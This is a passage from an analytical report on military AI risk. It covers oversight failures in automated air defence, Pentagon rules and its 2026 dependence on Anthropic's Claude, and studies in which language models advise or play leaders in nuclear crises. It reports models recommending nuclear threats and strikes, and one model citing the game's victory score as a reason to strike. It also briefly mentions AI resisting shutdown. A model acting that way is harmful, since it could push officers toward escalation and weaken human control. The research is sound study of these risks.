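Authority to intervene did not prevent the mistake either. The Navy expects sailors to challenge a superior's mistake, which it calls "forceful backup". A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed friendly markings on one of the supposed missiles, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Others called for a ceasefire, but the ship's crew ignored or did not hear them. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* adds that, according to the investigation, the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

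The Navy put most of the blame on command. Its investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and concluded that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. The Navy put the next largest share on training. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had missed the planning for that night's operations.

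Automation deserves more of the blame than the quotation about the captain suggests, because people can hardly use good information if they do not know which displays to believe. The Navy seems to accept this, since a senior officer said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis, the ship's combat system. Still, the main failure differed from the one in 2003, when the Patriot crew trusted a false classification they had little means of checking. People in the strike group had evidence that the targets were friendly but did not get the captain to act on it.

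Neither case involved modern AI, but they document weak oversight in automated air defence, even when a human makes the final decision. Experiments provide evidence of weak oversight for software that proposes targets, but the evidence from Gaza and Iran is too disputed to classify the problem as documented for that software.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on human control of autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It allows them but requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Weapons must pass realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop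 or request further instructions.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before deployment. One of several exemptions from this review covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them. This exemption would probably cover many uses of Patriot and Aegis, the kind of weapon for which failures of oversight are best documented. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing and design requirements.

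The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines or any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion matters most for nuclear risk. Software that interprets early-warning data, chatbots that draft intelligence reports, and Maven all appear to fall outside the rule unless the Pentagon treats them as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would close much of this gap in coverage.

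The word "appropriate" weakens the requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not define an appropriate level of judgment or specify who decides. American allies use similar wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum review time or catch rate. The Pentagon could set a separate minimum for each type of system, since one number could not suit both a ship's gun that has seconds to fire and a strike planned over several days.

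The rule may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, Trump's memorandum called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The deadline passed in early September with no public sign of a new version, so the January 2023 text is the latest available.

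Even a good rule depends on officials to carry it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible AI principles. The office that helps staff apply those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Three of the officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, which is when the Pentagon would need to record how long reviewers take and how often they refuse.

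## Checking whether forces could work without the AI

Monitoring a deployed system is of little use if the force cannot act on what it learns. Suppose that in wartime a headquarters discovers that its targeting software often mistakes clinics for barracks. A staff that can work without the software for two weeks can switch it off while engineers fix the fault. A staff that cannot will probably keep using it and hope that reviewers catch the mistakes. Strategic dependence can therefore turn a known error into a lasting one. (Whether an AI system could itself resist shutdown is a separate question, which belongs to the loss-of-control pathway.)

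Dependence takes three forms, each with its own indicator.

| Form | Why the force keeps the system | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | No replacement is ready | Days until an approved substitute does the same task on the same network |
| Human | Staff have lost the old skill, or too few people still have it | Output and errors of staff working with the system off, compared with results before the force adopted it |
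| Competitive | Leaders fear that a rival will gain if they stop | Whether leaders keep a system they have reason to distrust, and cite a rival when they explain why |

Dependence on AI in general also differs from dependence on one supplier. A force that could swap one company's model for another's overnight would not depend on either company, but it might still be unable to work without any model. Swapping helps when the fault is in one model, but not when every model uses the same outdated database.

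### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic, its main supplier of language models, just as a war began, which makes the episode a rough natural experiment in technical dependence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. By February 2026 it was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) reports that this was because Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which the Pentagon uses heavily.

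The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman denied that it wanted either, but officials objected to a company setting limits at all. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that the model might stop working during a mission. Anthropic's executives replied that they could not guarantee that Claude would perform safely in lethal operations without human supervision.

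On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and allowed six months for the phase-out. The war with Iran began the next day. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces used Claude in the strikes within hours of the ban. Its unnamed sources said Central Command used the model for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The phase-out period allowed commanders to keep using Claude, but their choice to do so suggests that they had no substitute they preferred.

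A Pentagon memo of 6 March set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's AI. CBS News reported that the removal would extend to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, with exemptions only where "no viable alternative exists". The order's coverage of nuclear systems does not prove that any of them contained Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared memos and found that the deadline had slipped from 27 August to 2 September and again to 29 September.

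Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. In August officials said that they had replaced Claude in close to 100% of the military systems that had used it, and had stopped using it in Maven altogether. Yet several people told the BBC in early October that the Pentagon had used Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which does not rule out other uses.

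Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The California case involved a law about adversaries, while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority in Washington thought that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery.

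On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely.

### Four days or seven months

The Pentagon disputes that it was ever short of good models. In *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of a New York Times article, an official said the military had kept immediate access to the world's most advanced systems despite the ban. As evidence, the official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

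The statement that use had stopped came 220 days after Hegseth's announcement. The four-day figure can also be right, because it measures only how long it took to add a new version of a model from a company that already had a Pentagon contract. The official did not say which tasks staff could do with the new version by then. Replacing Claude in Maven meant rebuilding prompts and automated workflows that developers had made with Anthropic's coding tool, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, Air Force Times, 2026).

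Access never lapsed, partly because the military kept using Claude. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to other products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Other parts of the military moved sooner. A Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Corps would use Maven without Claude.

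Seven months probably overstates the engineering work. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn the Pentagon's April memo into an order of less than a page. Some staff slowed the removal because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. On the other hand, the supplier cooperated, which it could not have done if it had gone bankrupt or lost its data centres to an attack. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered models and engineers at nominal cost for as long as the transition took.

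Technical dependence on one supplier is therefore documented. For months during a war, American forces used a product that their leadership had labelled a security risk, and the official in charge of replacing it said this could not be done quickly. The dependence was temporary, and in October Palantir's technology chief said that the change had not hampered operations, though his company had an interest in saying so (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the West Point study, told the BBC the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play".

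The Pentagon replaced one company's models with those of other companies, so the episode doesn't show whether the military could do without AI. The only direct evidence comes from an official who told Reuters that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Some of the work therefore remained possible, but nobody has published how much slower it was or how many errors staff made. The claim that the military technically depends on AI in general remains speculative.

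Contractors may not even know which of their applications rely on Claude, because software companies build on each other's products. In August the Air Force told contractors to hold off removing Anthropic's products. A force that cannot list where it uses a model cannot plan to work without it, so a complete inventory would be a useful first indicator of technical dependence.

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 was partly a response to the dispute. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blames the previous policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The new policy calls for models from several vendors and, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, requires companies to get government approval before disabling or modifying a system that troops rely on. Using several vendors should reduce dependence on a single supplier,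 but the policy could increase dependence on AI in general, since units with a guaranteed supply have less reason to practise manual procedures. A company that found a dangerous fault in its model would also need permission to withdraw the model.

### Whether people lose the old skill

Public evidence on skill loss comes mainly from civilian work. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many struggled with mental tasks that computers normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This pattern is worrying for military staffs, whose work is mostly mental.

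Doctors looking for growths during colonoscopies do work closer to that of an analyst who scans images. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help with this task. In examinations without the AI, doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

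Experiments on analogous work support the claim that people come to depend on AI, but no public study has tested whether intelligence analysts or targeting officers get worse at their work after a year of using Maven. Forces can relearn lost skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS.

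A force may also remember how to work manually but no longer have enough people to do it. The twenty people who handle targeting with Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps could all remember the manual method perfectly, but they would still be a hundredth of the workforce it once required. Headcount is easy to track, and a plan to return to manual work is not credible unless it includes a source for the extra people.

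Exercises and accidents give some idea of what happens when digital systems are missing. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to prevent interception, and his forces sank sixteen American warships in the simulation before the organisers restarted it. Critics dispute how realistic the game was, and Van Riper chose to use couriers rather than being forced to by a system failure.

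The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro had no such choice in March 2019, when ransomware crippled its computers worldwide. Some plants switched to manual operation, with help from retired workers who knew the old paper procedures, and one large division initially ran at about half its capacity. Neither case involved modern AI, but Norsk Hydro's reliance on retired workers suggests that an organisation gradually loses the ability to return to manual work as the people who know how to do it leave.

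### A switch-off exercise

Armed forces could measure dependence much more directly. Several headquarters would each fight two simulated wars, one with AI and one without, in random order and with scenarios of similar difficulty. Maps, databases and email would stay available, so that the exercise tested the loss of AI and not of computers in general. Each simulation would last a week, because a staff can hide a shortfall for a day or two by working without sleep.

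| Task | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Sorting incoming intelligence | Hours until the commander hears of an important change; share of changes missed |
| Checking and ranking targets | Targets checked per day; planted errors caught |
| Filing situation reports | Delay; factual mistakes |
| Interpreting simulated warning data | False alarms passed on; attacks missed |

A staff would count as dependent on AI if it could not do the minimum required without it, but not if it were merely slower. Before the exercise, commanders should write down the minimum they need for each task. Suppose a staff checks 400 targets a day with AI and 90 without it. It could switch the software off if the war plan requires 80 a day, but not if the plan requires 340, roughly the American daily average in Iran. A more ambitious plan can therefore create dependence even if no one has lost any skill.

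To find out why a staff failed, the organisers could run the same week with veterans who did the work before AI arrived. If the veterans reach the minimum and newer staff do not, the problem is lost skill, and training might fix it. If both groups fail, there are too few people or no adequate older tool. Another week with a different company's model would show whether the staff depend on one supplier or on AI in general.

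Staffs might also catch a larger share of planted errors with the AI off, because they would check fewer targets. Commanders would then know how much error detection they give up for speed when they use the AI.

The same exercise could test competitive dependence. Halfway through a week with AI, the organisers would tell every commander that the software gets one target in twenty wrong. They would also tell half of them that the enemy has paused a similar system, and the other half that the enemy is still using its own. If commanders in the second group were much less willing to switch the software off, fear of the rival would be the likely reason. The organisers would need many commanders, which a war college could supply more easily than a headquarters.

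### Whether fear of a rival rules out restraint

The strongest version of the competitive claim, that no state will give up a useful military technology while a rival might keep it, is false. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and secretly expanded its programme, so the fear of a cheating rival was justified, but the United States did not rebuild its arsenal. In 1972 the two countries also agreed to limit their missile defences, and the limits lasted until the United States withdrew thirty years later.

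Restraint can also be brief. In 1978, President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. President Reagan ordered its production in 1981.

These cases are only a partial guide to AI. A country with nuclear weapons lost fairly little by giving up biological ones, and satellites could check the limits on missile defences. Giving up military AI would mean losing the staff time it already saves, and satellites can't count software. Countries would lose less by restricting a single use, such as launching nuclear weapons automatically, than by restricting AI as a whole. Soviet leaders seem to have chosen this narrower kind of restraint for Perimetr.

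The United States responded to competitive pressure differently in two cases in 2026. Hegseth's January strategy treated moving too slowly as the greater danger. Officials let the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, keep using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a recently departed official said shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament". But the government gave up Claude at the start of a war, even though many of its own users considered it the best model available. Fear of falling behind did not outweigh Hegseth's objection to the supplier's conditions. The most likely explanation is that officials saw other companies' models as adequate replacements for Claude but knew of none for Mythos.

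Accounts from a few officials, most of them unnamed, indicate that fear of a rival can help keep a banned system in use. The argument needs the stronger claim that leaders will keep using an AI system they know to be dangerously unreliable because a rival has one too. That claim remains speculative. Judge Lin found no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the officials who kept using Mythos were not doing so despite known errors.

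## Testing what language models advise in a crisis

A staff that relies on a language model for routine work will probably also ask it for advice in a crisis. American forces reportedly used Claude for simulated battles during the war with Iran, and Peters wants the Pentagon to study escalation with such models. Bad advice can start the misinformed-decision pathway even if every fact in it is correct, for instance if a model recommends a nuclear threat when talks would have ended the crisis.

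Researchers have tested what models advise with three main designs.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open simulation, in which models play rival leaders | How threats and responses build up over many turns | Whether the result comes from the models or from the rules of the game |
| Comparison with experts, in which people and models face the same crisis | Whether models choose more force than people do | Whether the difference holds in other crises |
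| Fixed-choice benchmark, in which models pick from a short list of actions | How answers change when researchers alter one detail | What would happen next, and what the model would have advised without the list |

All three designs record what a model chooses. In real use, an officer would read the advice first and could reject it.

### The studies of 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early simulation. One language model played all eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a language model then described the consequences. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

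Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that all five models in that study escalated at first and that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base performed worst. It was also the model least like a product, because it was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that rewards answers human raters prefer. Developers normally put a model through this stage before selling it as an assistant. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers.

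The other models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. All date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. However, according to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, and better reasoning did not prevent it.

Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Of the three designs, this is the most useful for judging whether AI makes advice worse, because it compares the models with people. But the game had no nuclear options, and the models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation.

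### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

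On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then sent a signal declaring what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, adapted from Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw a description of each option but not the number assigned to it. The side whose option had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game.

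Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

In nine games the scenario set no deadline, though play stopped after 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The deadlines reversed the results. The win counts in the table below exclude games in which a model played itself, but the last three rows include both sides of those games.

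| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Reached the level of threatening cities or higher | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

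Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached the level of a tactical strike in all eight games. In one of them, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then on turn 19 of 20 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned them into an all-out nuclear attack.

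An accident also caused GPT-5.2's other all-out war, after the model had chosen to issue a final nuclear warning. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario that included a warning of an imminent enemy first strike. The two accidents are not evidence that GPT-5.2 would choose to destroy cities, but they illustrate how an accident can lead to all-out war when an adviser recommends escalating almost that far.

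The most quoted result is that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use. This probably overstates how many included an actual strike. Payne counts every action from a tactical strike upwards as use, but two of the higher options, a threat against cities and a final warning, are only threats. A model that jumped from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Ten times, Claude went as far as threatening cities and no higher. Payne has published the full results, so other researchers could recount them.

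Actions at this level were also much rarer per decision than per game. Of the models' about 650 choices, 28 were tactical strikes or more severe actions taken before a game's final turn. Opponents backed down after only four of the 28. However, each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, along with the other's action, so a warning could not prevent the act it announced.

No model chose any of the eight options that Payne classes as de-escalation, which range from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. He concludes that the models would reduce violence but never accommodate an opponent or withdraw. However, the mildest option they did choose, in 6.9% of decisions, was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, and many diplomats would call that a withdrawal. The models never gave up anything they had held at the start.

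### Eight models and 151 scenarios

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed-choice design on a much larger scale. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other states from building them. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

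In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The headline figure is the share of answers recommending either nuclear option, which ranged from 8% to 23%. Nearly all of those answers recommended a threat.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Either | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
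| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 9.9% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 20.3% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 8.3% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 15.1% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 15.5% | 37% |

A program that picked at random would choose a nuclear option 40% of the time and nuclear use 20% of the time. Every model was well below both figures, so one can reasonably read the table as evidence of restraint. Jensen and colleagues worry more about the threats, because tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make them seem normal.

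All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of the disagreement is minor, such as a switch between threatening and using conventional force. More worryingly, for 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and receive opposite advice, and they wouldn't know unless they compared answers.

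Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not make a model safe. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and for 78% of its nuclear answers, it also gave a non-nuclear answer to the same prompt.

A model's restraint in one kind of decision is also a poor guide to its restraint in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models recommended against building nuclear weapons at least 98.9% of the time.

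Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the level of a tactical strike in every deadline game that Payne ran, but it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. In Payne's games it played a leader who was losing, while in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues it advised on a single decision. Neither figure is the model's "true" rate. An armed force that tested GPT-5.2 only with the benchmark would miss how it behaves when it is losing and time is running out.

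### Whether simple instructions reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter think calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can reduce escalation with simple measures. They repeated part of Rivera's simulation, using only the scenario that starts in peacetime. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They either changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is, or added fewer than 50 words of instructions.

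| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to balance aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, the model still escalated as the days went on, but less. Its average escalation score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1, and nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten original simulations to none. The fall in nuclear actions is encouraging but weak evidence, since all six could have come from one or two simulations that escalated unusually far.

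These results are a good reason to dismiss the strongest pessimistic claim, that language models escalate whatever users do. They are weaker evidence that the problem is solved, because Elbaum and Panter tested one small model ten times per change. They also acknowledge that their scores don't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered at once would score very well. Starting in peacetime is also an easy test of restraint, since GPT-5.2 looked restrained in Payne's games until it faced a deadline.

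If a few dozen words can halve a model's escalation score, a hawkish staff could presumably raise it with a few dozen others, perhaps without meaning to. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change, so a force would have to test how its own model responds to such wording.

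### Whether the results would carry over to a real crisis

Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and deaths did not affect who won. A president is not scored this way, but GPT-5.2 gave the score as a reason for its strikes on turn 19, noting that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)".

Some of the scenario texts also encouraged nuclear use. One stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that then launched a nuclear attack was partly following the text.

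The same problem affects the reversal under deadlines. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, most of them with higher stakes, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. That supports his explanation, but the scenario is not on his list of open-ended games. There were also few games. If deadlines made no difference, there would still be about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins fell in deadline games. Running every scenario with and without a deadline, perhaps fifty times each, would settle the matter cheaply.

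The game's incentives cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because all three models played under the same rules and behaved differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons. Real leaders who are losing a war also have reasons to gamble. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the rates of nuclear use than on the finding that a model can be restrained in one situation and reckless in another.

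Fixed lists distort results in another way, because they leave out most of what diplomats do. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "none of the above" to a sample of their prompts. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms control answers, all 14 of which proposed conditional cooperation. When the two specialists compared 40 such proposals with the models' original answers, eight were more restrained or cooperative, four were more forceful, and the other 28 showed no clear change. In this small sample, the list made models look slightly more forceful than they did without it. A longer list does not guarantee restraint, though, since Payne's models could choose from eight kinds of concession and used none.

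Role-play may matter more, because Payne's game cast one side as a premier who was "unpredictable", "cunning" and "dramatic", with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini wrote that its unpredictable reputation was a tool, it was partly repeating its brief. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is a fair reason to think the differences between models are real, but it does not show how any model would behave if a staff officer asked for an assessment without assigning it a role.

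Small changes of wording also affect the answers. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. In their own benchmark, the average share of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and just under 10% when it advised the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias, and some answers about China did mention its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But in an earlier benchmark by Jensen's team, on foreign policy in general, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The effect of naming a country evidently depends on the question, so a military cannot assume that a model that gives it cautious advice on one subject will do so on every subject.

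Without human answers to the same scenarios, nobody can say whether recommending a nuclear threat 8% or 23% of the time is a lot. In one scenario, conventional strikes have already destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal, and many human advisers might recommend a nuclear threat at that point too. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts disagree so sharply that it would have required a large and varied group. They recommend that comparison for future research.

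The models in all these studies are also older than the ones armed forces are now adopting. The version of Claude that Payne tested dates from May 2025. Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into service is shorter than the time most researchers need to design, run and publish a study. A military system adds its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system separately.

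### Officers with and without the model's advice

Experiments support the claim that language models sometimes recommend nuclear threats and, more rarely, nuclear use. The claim that their advice would make a commander more likely to escalate is still speculative, because no one in these studies had to make a decision after receiving a model's advice. People in the West Point experiment did receive advice, but it was about identifying an aircraft, not about whether to escalate a war.

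Researchers could run an experiment with 100 mid-career officers at war colleges. Each officer would work through ten crises and choose a response to each, with a model's written advice for five crises selected at random and without it for the other five.

The models' inconsistency allows a precise test of whether their advice influences officers. For about a quarter of the escalation prompts in the benchmark, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question. The researchers could use those prompts and randomly assign each officer one of the model's real answers to read. If officers who read the nuclear answer choose nuclear options more often than officers who read the non-nuclear one, the advice must be the cause, since everything else about the crisis is the same.

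| What to vary | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Advice or no advice | Whether the model changes decisions at all |
| A nuclear or a non-nuclear answer from the same model | How far officers follow the direction of the advice |
| A label naming an AI system or a human staff officer | Whether officers trust the source differently |
| Five minutes or an hour to decide | Whether haste makes officers follow advice more |

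The experiment would produce 1,000 decisions, 500 of them with advice. As with planted errors, telling a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 cases in each group. This experiment would need somewhat more, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. Nuclear use is too rare to measure this way. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 decisions in each group, so threats and conventional attacks would have to be the main measures.

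The researchers would also need human advice on the same crises for comparison. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 15% of crises and human staff in 5%. If officers who would not otherwise have made the threat follow such a recommendation 30% of the time, replacing the staff with the model would raise the rate of nuclear threats by about 3 percentage points. If the staff recommended such threats more often than the model, replacing them would lower the rate.

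A commander who ignores a real attack makes a mistake, so less escalation is not always better. The adversary should therefore be preparing to attack in half of the scenarios and holding an exercise in the other half, with the truth hidden from the officers. Good advice would help them tell the two apart. There is some reason to think a model could do this. In one of Payne's games, Claude received a warning of an imminent attack and began by pulling its forces back. Its reasoning was that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent.

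Senior commanders rarely decide alone, so a second round should use teams. A team might reject advice that a single officer would accept, and the players in Wehsener's nuclear command game did tend to reject advice. Whether they played alone or in teams, the officers would know that nobody could die, so the absolute rates would mean little. The differences between groups would still be informative, because every group would know this.

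The human part of the experiment should stay useful longer than the models do. Once researchers know how often officers follow each kind of advice, they can test a new model on the same crises within days of its release and estimate how its advice would change officers' decisions. They would have to repeat the human part every few years, as officers get used to such tools and come to trust them more or less.

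## Testing whether speed and automation make states escalate

An officer who reads a model's advice can still reject it. On the fast-interaction pathway, opposing systems respond to each other before any officer has that chance. The pathway has four steps:

1. One side's system detects something it classifies as hostile and responds under a rule its commanders set in advance, for example by firing at a drone.
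2. The other side's system responds to that response.
3. Commanders on each side see the damage and assume that the other side's leaders ordered it, though nobody did.
4. Leaders have to choose the next move before they can consult their advisers or call each other.

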